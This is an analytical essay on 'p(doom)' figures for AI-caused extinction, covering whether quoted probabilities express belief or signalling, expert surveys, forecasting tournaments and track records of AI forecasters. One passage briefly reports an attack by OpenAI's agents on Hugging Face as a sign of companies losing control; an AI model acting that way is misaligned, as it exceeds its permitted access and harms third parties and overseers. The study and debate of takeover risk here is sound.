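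A rough number can also be enough for making policy. Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whom Marcus quotes, argues that p(doom) matters only for particular decisions, because people who think the risk is higher will accept larger sacrifices to reduce it. He recommends first working out which probabilities would change the decision. If the right policy is the same at 10% and at 90%, and every plausible estimate lies between them, nobody needs a more exact figure. The LessWrong post that reproduces Yudkowsky's complaints also defends numbers, at least when people give them as ranges, because words such as "probably" mean different things to different people.

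Yudkowsky's main objection is that a single figure doesn't show which actions a person favours. Suppose two people agree that superintelligence, if companies build it soon, is 90% likely to kill everyone. One expects governments to stop the companies and puts the chance that they build it at 10%, so her p(doom) is 9%. The other puts that chance at 90%, so his is 81%. They would look like opponents on Shapira's programme, but they agree about how dangerous the technology is and might well support the same treaty.

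If Anyone Builds It adds that quoting p(doom) can encourage defeatism. If many people have a high p(doom) because they think the world could prevent disaster but won't, listeners may conclude that prevention is impossible and give up on it. The site still collects experts' figures, on the grounds that even a 5% chance of AI killing everyone would be an emergency.

Yudkowsky also complains that most people lack the training in calibration to give a meaningful answer, and that p(doom) works socially like an astrological sign. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several different questions the term can stand for, including death within five to ten years and death soon after superintelligence arrives. King also thinks the term has become a way for people worried about AI to show they belong to the group, and an easy target for everyone else. Neel Nanda, another AI researcher, declined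 to give an interviewer his p(doom), saying that he wasn't very confident in his answer and that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the guesses seem more important than they are.

Yudkowsky would replace p(doom) by asking people what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Several LessWrong users found this harder to answer than giving a p(doom). They wanted to know whose policy he meant and how small the remaining risk would have to be for extinction to count as prevented.

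Critics outside the field object to the number itself. Shendruk calls it "a hunch with a percent sign", supported only by the reputation of whoever states it, and argues that it distracts from harms that AI is already causing, such as fraud with faked videos. Harford points out that Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions, to define the event, set a deadline and wait, doesn't work when the event is everyone's death. Scoring would also favour low forecasts, because nobody would be alive to score them if the catastrophe happened. If Hubinger's decade passes safely, a forecast of 10% will have a Brier score of 0.01 and LeCun's supposed 0.01% a score of almost zero (lower is better). Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, which people would survive to check.

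Marcus had answered part of this in 2023. He argued that a risk isn't small just because people can't estimate it well, and that governments take precautions against engineered diseases without knowing how likely they are. His argument doesn't make any particular figure credible, and Shendruk is right that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. But her objection applies equally to figures near zero and to Hubinger's 10%.

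Some of the trouble comes from asking people for one probability when they have several. The LessWrong post proposes separating the chance of doom if companies build superintelligence soon, using present techniques, from the overall chance of doom. The two people who disagreed about governments would then both answer "90%" to the first question, but one would answer "9%" and the other "81%" to the second, which would show where they differed. One reader replied that companies won't still be using present techniques when they can build superintelligence, so the first answer could greatly overstate the danger, and that people would still confuse the two.

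## Whether quoted AI probabilities express belief, signalling or both

A person who says there is a 20% chance that AI will destroy humanity may believe it. The number may also be a signal, chosen partly to tell others something about the speaker or to influence them. Both can be true, since a sincere belief may also be useful to the person who holds it.

### What each explanation predicts

There are five main explanations for the AI probabilities that well-known people give, and each could account for very low numbers as well as high ones.

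| Explanation | Reason to give a high number | Reason to give a low number | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | The speaker thinks catastrophe is likely | The speaker thinks it is very unlikely | The same figure in public and in confidence |
| Marketing | A dangerous product sounds powerful | A safe product is easier to sell | Sellers shift their figures in public; people with nothing to sell do not |
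| Policy | To make governments act | To make governments hold back | Campaigners give stronger figures to politicians than to colleagues |
| Group membership | To fit in with people who worry about AI | To fit in with people who find the worry silly | Figures cluster by social circle and change when people change circles |
| Fear of disapproval | Colleagues at a safety organisation may frown on a low number | Employers may object to a high one, or listeners may think the speaker a crank | Confidential figures differ from public ones, in a direction that depends on the audience |

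The marketing explanation got a lot of attention after the resignation at Anthropic in September 2026. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology's power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) goes further, claiming that insiders who give such warnings mean that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

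A warning can help a company raise money even if the person giving it is really afraid, so its commercial effect doesn't reveal that person's motive. In a discussion that a Chinese news site summarized (凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026)), Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology news site TechCrunch, said she thought many researchers and executives were sincerely worried, but that investors might take danger as proof of a technical lead. Her colleague Sean O'Kane thought recent incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, looked more like companies losing control than like publicity.

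Campaigners can influence policy by choosing among figures without inflating any of them. *If Anyone Builds It*, for example, quotes Hinton's estimate of more than 50% but leaves out his 10–20%. The same page criticises many people in Silicon Valley for trading p(doom) numbers "a bit like baseball cards", which fits the explanation that people quote them to signal group membership. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* also suggests that some people use the term p(doom) to show that they belong. But clusters of similar numbers are weak evidence of this, because people who sincerely agree about AI also tend to seek each other out.

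Very low estimates deserve the same suspicion. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, puts the risk at 0%. Cosmos Institute objects that nobody can rule out an event whose conditions have never been tested. Andreessen has at least as clear a financial interest in a low estimate as Amodei has in a high one, but neither man's estimate is enough to show that he is insincere.

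### What researchers say in confidence

If famous people exaggerate for attention, their figures should be higher than those similar people give when their names won't be published. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest source of such figures, an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Different groups of participants answered slightly different questions about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

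| Cause and period | Answers | Mean | Median | Standard deviation (points) | Interquartile range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 23 | 19 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 22.2 | 19.9 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 26 | 29 |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. A journalist can therefore cite the same question to report that AI researchers see either a 5% risk (the median) or a 14% risk (the mean).

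The researchers' median answer of 5% is lower than most of the famous estimates, but many researchers gave answers just as high. For the question in the table's top row, the interquartile range, which is the gap between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list, is 19 percentage points. The lower answer must be between 0% and the median of 5%, so the upper one must be between 19% and 24%. About a quarter of the researchers therefore answered roughly 20% or more, which is as high as the figures that journalists attribute to Musk and the top of Hinton's 10–20% range.

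The survey may overstate how worried researchers are, because only 15% of those invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions took the perspective of "AI-doomers". If those who didn't take part would have given an average of 5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 7%, not 16%. Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader adds that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings.

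### Who gets quoted

Quoted figures can be higher than typical ones even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 researchers believe the risk is 20% and the other 750 believe it is 5%. If 10% of the first group give interviews, but only 2% of the second do, newspapers will quote 25 people who say 20% and 15 who say 5%. The median quoted figure will be 20%, although the median researcher believes 5%.

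People who doubt the danger may also be less willing to give a number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepts that AI poses serious risks but argues that nobody at an AI company should put a probability on extinction, because listeners will assume it rests on expertise and evidence. If many sceptics agree with Gold and stay silent, most published figures will come from people who are worried enough to speak.

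*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at Harvard University, shows how much estimates depend on who is asked. Before hearing a discussion of the subject, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, and the median answer was in the range of 40–60%. The question was adapted from one that had produced a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% among AI researchers two years earlier. The wording and answer format differed slightly, and AI had advanced since then, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, and few of them can have had an AI product to sell.

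Similar differences appear among specialists. In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a median answer of 30% and a mean of about 40%. Respondents from MIRI averaged 80%, and those from OpenAI about 21%.

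The OpenAI figure counts against the marketing explanation. These respondents answered in confidence, more than a year before ChatGPT made their employer famous, and their average was close to what AI executives have since said in public. If those executives were inflating their numbers to impress investors, researchers at such companies would probably have given much lower ones in private. But the comparison is inexact, because the survey went only to people who study long-term risks, and the drastically worse future it asked about need not involve any deaths.

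More recent estimates from specialists are also high. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Figures of 10% or 25%, like those from Hubinger and Amodei, are ordinary among the people they work with.

### The tournament and the newest panels

Panels that recruit people from outside AI safety produce lower figures. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. For AI alone, the figures were:

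| Outcome by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |

Nobody can score these forecasts until 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This gave participants little reason to exaggerate for attention, though it might have encouraged some to stay close to the answers they expected from others. Only about 30 AI experts took part.

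The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is larger and more recent. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. In May and June 2026, the organisers asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios:

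| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for the death of everyone within a decade is much higher than the panel's. Its median expert gave 5% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, assuming rapid progress. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus are closer to the panel. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 their average estimate of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

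The panel's members gave much higher probabilities to smaller disasters, which makes it less likely that fear of sounding alarmist explains their low figures. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public only 35%. The experts and superforecasters evidently expect AI to cause serious harm, but most of them see a big difference between that and the end of civilisation.

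Familiarity with the arguments may explain some of the gap between safety researchers and everyone else. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher probabilities. This could be because the arguments are persuasive or because people who are already worried spend more time on them.

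### Whether people lower their figures in public

The comments on the 2021 survey contain some of the most direct evidence of pressure to give low numbers. After two conversations with people who seemed likely to be sceptical, one commenter noticed that he had unintentionally given them unusually low probabilities that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. He had also felt uneasy about giving his real estimates in an earlier survey, in case they made him or his community look "a bit weird", but gave them anyway because he believed the survey was anonymous.

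Another comment suggested that this might be common because someone who calls a danger unlikely but worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a doomsday prophet. People may also keep quiet because they think a panic would lead to bad regulation or speed up the race to build AI.

If such pressure is strong, anonymous figures should be higher than public ones. One commenter compared the 2021 survey's results with about 15 earlier estimates, mostly from people at the same organisations, and found that only about three of those estimates were higher. But three earlier anonymous surveys produced lower figures than the 2021 survey, so anonymity can't be the whole explanation. The surveys also asked different questions of different people. In the 2021 survey, 19% of respondents who named their employer worked at MIRI, compared with 2% in another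 survey at about the same time, which found a median estimate of 10%.

The pressure may also have changed. In 2021 few people outside the field had heard of p(doom). By 2026 a high estimate could make someone famous, and at a company like Anthropic it might not surprise anyone.

### What people give up for their beliefs

Claims are easy to make, so people often judge a speaker's sincerity by what they have sacrificed. Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, thought Jacob Coxon's warning differed from those of AI executives because Coxon had given up his job over his view. Someone who only wanted to promote Anthropic's products would have been unlikely to leave a job there and forfeit unvested shares.

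In the summer of 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he would leave mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman was very worried about the danger and also didn't see much future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. The second reason makes the move less of a sacrifice, and so weaker evidence of how worried he is.

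Even a real sacrifice is weak evidence that someone believes the probability they quote. Gowers points out that if mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected benefit would be more than eight million lives. That would justify a career change whether someone thought the total risk was 2% or 50%. Gowers joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he didn't know how worried to be.

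He also admits that he had avoided the subject. He feared that if he came to believe in a 30% risk within five years, he would have to act on it to be able to look his young grandson in the face. Others may have low estimates for the same reason and report them sincerely.

*The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned fairly high probabilities, of about 10–25%, while their companies continue to develop AI. Continuing to develop it doesn't show whether they believe these figures. A chief executive who thinks the risk is 25% may conclude that stopping alone would not reduce it, because rivals would build the technology anyway. One who secretly thought the risk was 1% would also carry on, and could give the same explanation.

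The calm that Peck found among investors is no better evidence of what they believe, because no investment pays out after human extinction. An investor who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should still buy the shares that will do best in the other 90% of cases.

Bets have a similar problem, since nobody could collect winnings after human extinction. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose a sceptic gives a worried researcher $100 today, and the researcher promises to repay a larger sum in ten years if humanity survives. If both could otherwise earn 4% a year, the sceptic would want at least $148. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction by then at 10% would promise up to $164, to account for the chance of never having to repay.

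In effect, the researcher is borrowing at 5.1% a year instead of 4%. That difference of about one percentage point could easily reflect a need for cash or the sceptic's doubts about being repaid, so the bet would be poor evidence that the researcher believes in a 10% risk. Such a bet would be better evidence of belief in a very high risk, because someone who thought extinction within the decade was 50% likely should be willing to borrow at about 11.5%.

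### When the job or the evidence changes

If people choose probabilities to suit their employers, their estimates should change when they change jobs. LeCun's estimate apparently did not change. He dismissed the danger from AI as Meta's chief AI scientist and still dismissed it in 2026, after moving to AMI Labs. This suggests he believes what he says, although both employers develop AI and could benefit from public confidence in it.

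Paul Christiano left OpenAI, later worked for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Axios reports that he wrote on his return that if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently and "most people could die". His new position had not stopped him from warning publicly about the risk, but he gave no probability this time, so one can't tell whether his estimate had changed.

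Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. The increase could reflect advocacy, since his organisation campaigns on the issue, but it is weak evidence of signalling because it coincided with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which led many people to expect powerful AI much sooner.

### Hinton's two estimates

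Geoffrey Hinton has been unusually open about the difference between his own estimate and the one he gives the public. In 2024 he explained why he said 10–20% instead of more than 50%: "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less."

Forecasters sometimes distinguish a person's independent impression from their all-things-considered estimate, which also takes other people's views into account. Both can be sincere. A doctor who thinks a lump is probably cancer, but learns that four respected colleagues disagree, may reasonably tell the patient that it probably isn't.

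Hinton's adjustment was large. If he started at 50%, he would have had to give the median researcher's 5% a weight of 78% to end up at 15%. He could also have reached his 10–20% range by ignoring his own reasoning and adopting the researchers' mean of 16.2%. A listener who hears only "10–20%" therefore learns much more about his colleagues' views than about what persuaded him to leave Google.

A forecaster who lowers an estimate out of respect for colleagues' views looks just like one who lowers it to avoid seeming alarmist. Hinton gave his estimate both before and after adjusting for colleagues' views, so anyone can see the adjustment, but most people give only one figure. A commenter on the 2021 survey proposed asking everyone for both, and predicted that the adjusted estimates would be closer together. If they were, the public might be hearing about a consensus that depends on researchers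 copying each other.

The probabilities Hinton gives in public also vary between interviews. When an interviewer asked in July 2025 whether he put the risk of catastrophe in the next 20 years at about 20%, he replied "More or less, yes", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In another interview, reported in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he said the probability of an AI takeover was "very likely more than 1%".

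If the risk is the same every year, Hinton's 20% over 20 years amounts to about 11% over ten, which is close to Hubinger's figure. Because Hinton had left Google two years earlier to speak freely, the agreement makes it harder to dismiss Hubinger's number as something only a company about to sell shares would say.

### Whether there is a settled number to distort

All of this assumes that people have a probability in mind and then decide whether to reveal it, but many may not. A typical machine learning researcher may have no belief that a percentage could represent, and may give one only to answer a survey question. The public number would then not misstate a private one, because no private one would exist.

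The answers to the 2023 survey support this view. Extinction caused by human inability to control AI is one form of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than AI-caused extinction overall. Yet researchers asked about the narrower risk gave a mean estimate of 19.4%, compared with 16.2% among those asked about the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, but a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey found the same pattern.

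The same researchers also divided 100% among the possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, of AI that can outperform humans at every task. They gave an average of 9% to outcomes as bad as extinction. That is well below the averages in the direct questions about extinction, even though here they were asked to assume that such AI would exist, which should have raised their estimates.

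Question format affects the public's answers even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of very unlikely events. Specialists can be sensitive to format too. The survey that found a median of 10% in 2021 offered 14 answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

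Cosmos Institute argues that these numbers are so unstable because no observation can correct them. Parish registers would have exposed the error if a 17th-century statistician had doubled his estimate of child mortality in London, but no observation will show that a researcher is wrong to raise an estimate of AI doom from 5% to 7.5%. The essay compares AI researchers to cardiologists who examine the same scans and put the risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%, and concludes that such a range is about as useful as no number.

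The comparison exaggerates how much researchers disagree, because it uses the extremes. In the 2023 survey, the lower quartile of answers was under 5% and the upper quartile was under 25%. That range is still wide, but most people within it would agree that the risk is neither negligible nor overwhelming. Some individuals also have firm views. Yudkowsky has written a book defending his, and LeCun has held his through a change of employer.

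A person without a settled estimate can signal without lying. Suppose a researcher thinks any probability from 5% to 40% is defensible. She might say 30% to a senator who seems complacent and 10% to a colleague who thinks the subject is silly, and mean it both times. The commenter who gave sceptics low estimates by accident may have been doing something like this. In such cases, there is no clear answer to whether the number is a belief or a signal, because the audience helped to produce the belief.

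### How an experiment could separate the explanations

The surveys compare famous people with others who answered anonymously, often to different questions. A better test would ask the same people the same question in public and in private.

Researchers could ask several hundred AI specialists to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050. They would tell a random half that a newspaper would print their answers and names, and the other half that nobody would see their individual answers, only the average. Because the split was random, any large difference between the halves would be due to publicity. If named answers were higher than anonymous ones among employees of AI companies but not among academics, that would support the marketing explanation. If named answers were lower among both employees and academics, fear of seeming alarmist would be a more likely explanation.

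The experiment would have to be large because the answers vary so much. With a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, as in the 2023 survey, each group would need about 330 people for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

Some participants should give their probabilities confidentially twice, a few months apart. If their two answers differed by 15 percentage points, a similar gap between someone's public and private figures would not be a sign of dishonesty. Answers that hardly changed would be evidence against the view that people have no settled number.

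Participants who had already publicly stated an estimate might repeat it, as many economists do in anonymous surveys. The organisers could make this harder by asking separately for the chance that anyone builds superintelligence by 2050 and the chance of extinction if they do. Few people have published both, and the organisers could then multiply the two answers and compare the result with the participant's public estimate.

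The Delphi method offers some of the privacy this would need. Experts rate risks anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their ratings over several rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel that used the method in late 2025. The first round would be the most useful here, because by the second the experts have begun to adjust to their colleagues, as Hinton did.

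## How visible AI forecasters have performed

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but many of the people who make them also predict AI's capabilities or revenue by a certain date. Some of those dates have passed, and on many of these questions cautious forecasters did worse than bold ones because AI improved faster than most people expected.

### The short-term questions in the 2022 tournament

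The tournament in which superforecasters and AI specialists gave such different extinction estimates also asked about nearer-term events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes. Four of those 38 were about tests of AI ability, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

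| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better than the superforecasters on all four, but still not well. If the Olympiad question is scored as yes-or-no, the specialists' forecast earns a Brier score of about 0.84 and the superforecasters' about 0.95, both far worse than a forecast of 50% would earn.

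AI experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier experiment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the experiment, which Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both groups predicted scores on MATH and other tests, and the actual results fell in the far upper tail of their forecasts.

Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, because less accurate forecasts on other subjects offset the specialists' advantage on AI. Climate specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists also expected a lower price for hydrogen made with renewable electricity than superforecasters did, and the actual price was higher than either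 group's forecast. Specialists may expect their own technology to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for carbon capture.

Individuals in both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but lost to two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

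### Panels and surveys since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose monthly surveys Murphy and colleagues describe, has now run long enough that some of its forecasts can be checked against what happened. Todd (2026) made this comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd is a member of the panel and argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he had a reason to conclude that others had underestimated progress. But he also lists his own misses, most of which were underestimates too.

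In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average. AI had reached 53% a year before that date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve 60% or more of that test's hard problems by 2030.

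METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that a model completes with 80% success, judged by how long they take a human expert. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, almost matching both forecasts.

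Superforecasters also seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would catch up with them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) describes a survey about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by people and AI systems. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. AI had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The survey asked about beating superforecasters rather than matching them, so the 2028 forecast could still turn out close.

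The panel predicted too slow a pace in some areas, but not for the economy. Most members expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

Enthusiasts in one survey forecast AI test scores more accurately. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, most of whom found the survey through posts on X or an AI newsletter, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

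| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
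| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The enthusiasts' FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. It was also higher than what most panel members, forecasting months later, predicted for the end of 2026. On revenue, even the enthusiasts expected only about half of what the companies earned. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that a correct one would have raised their forecast to no more than about $19 billion.

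They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as saying 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much about accuracy.

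Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 made slightly more accurate forecasts than those who expected it earlier, but the difference could easily be chance. Ajeya Cotra, a well-known AI forecaster who came third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

### The forecasts about mathematics

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054.

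OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid motion, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof has 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. The median researcher's forecast was wrong by about 28 years.

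A few prominent people had been much closer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. His estimate was off by only a few months, although a rival solved one first. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with one of the few correct forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics, made in July 2025. Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

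Few forecasters knew how much to trust statements like Hassabis's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland says he had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating. He gave the statement a lot of weight and put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 at 40%, compared with a median of about 20% among both experts and superforecasters.

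Mayland gave only 2% for the same event by 2027, and under the question's rules he will almost certainly be right. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication, so a solution published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. Mayland will therefore earn a nearly perfect score by accounting for the rules, while someone who correctly expected a solution in 2026 but overlooked them could score very badly. The same rule may have lowered other people's forecasts for 2030, so the panel's 20% doesn't necessarily show how quickly its members expected AI to improve.

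### Predictions by well-known people

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 entries. The prediction about an Olympiad gold medal was a hit, and the other four, listed first in the table below, were misses.

| Forecaster | Said in | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome as of December 2026 |
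|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists | 2021 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, according to the ledger |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, according to the ledger |
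| Demis Hassabis | Early 2025 | AI might solve a Millennium problem | Mid-2026 | Solved in September 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | The largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion | September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 1999 | Computers match human intelligence | 2029 | Not yet due |

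Some of these verdicts depend on how the prediction was worded. Musk said "probably" and Altman said "may", so a single failure can't show that either was overconfident. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but didn't make clear whose code he meant. He later said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and some companies it works with. The agents Altman predicted did join some workplaces, at least among programmers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes that by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year.

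Todd judges the heads of AI companies much more kindly than a record of one correct prediction in five would suggest. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that a listener would have done well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

The ledger and Todd can both be right. A ledger of hits and misses counts a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never comes true. It also consists mostly of claims that something will happen by a certain date, which can be wrong only by being too early. Because it lists prominent predictions, it omits a researcher's guess of 2054, the largest error about AI and mathematics.

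*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Many readers thought this timeline was absurdly fast. In February 2026, its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a predicted year of progress would take about 18 months. Counting each prediction separately, instead of averaging by category, would have given 75% or 84%.

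Kokotajlo and his co-authors had by then become more cautious, and his median date for the full automation of coding had moved to 2029. In November they reversed course. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution. They calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by that date. METR's estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Still, the speed-up apparently surprised some of the most famous believers in fast AI progress.

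All of them now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows it down. This is the scenario's central prediction, and nobody can score it yet.

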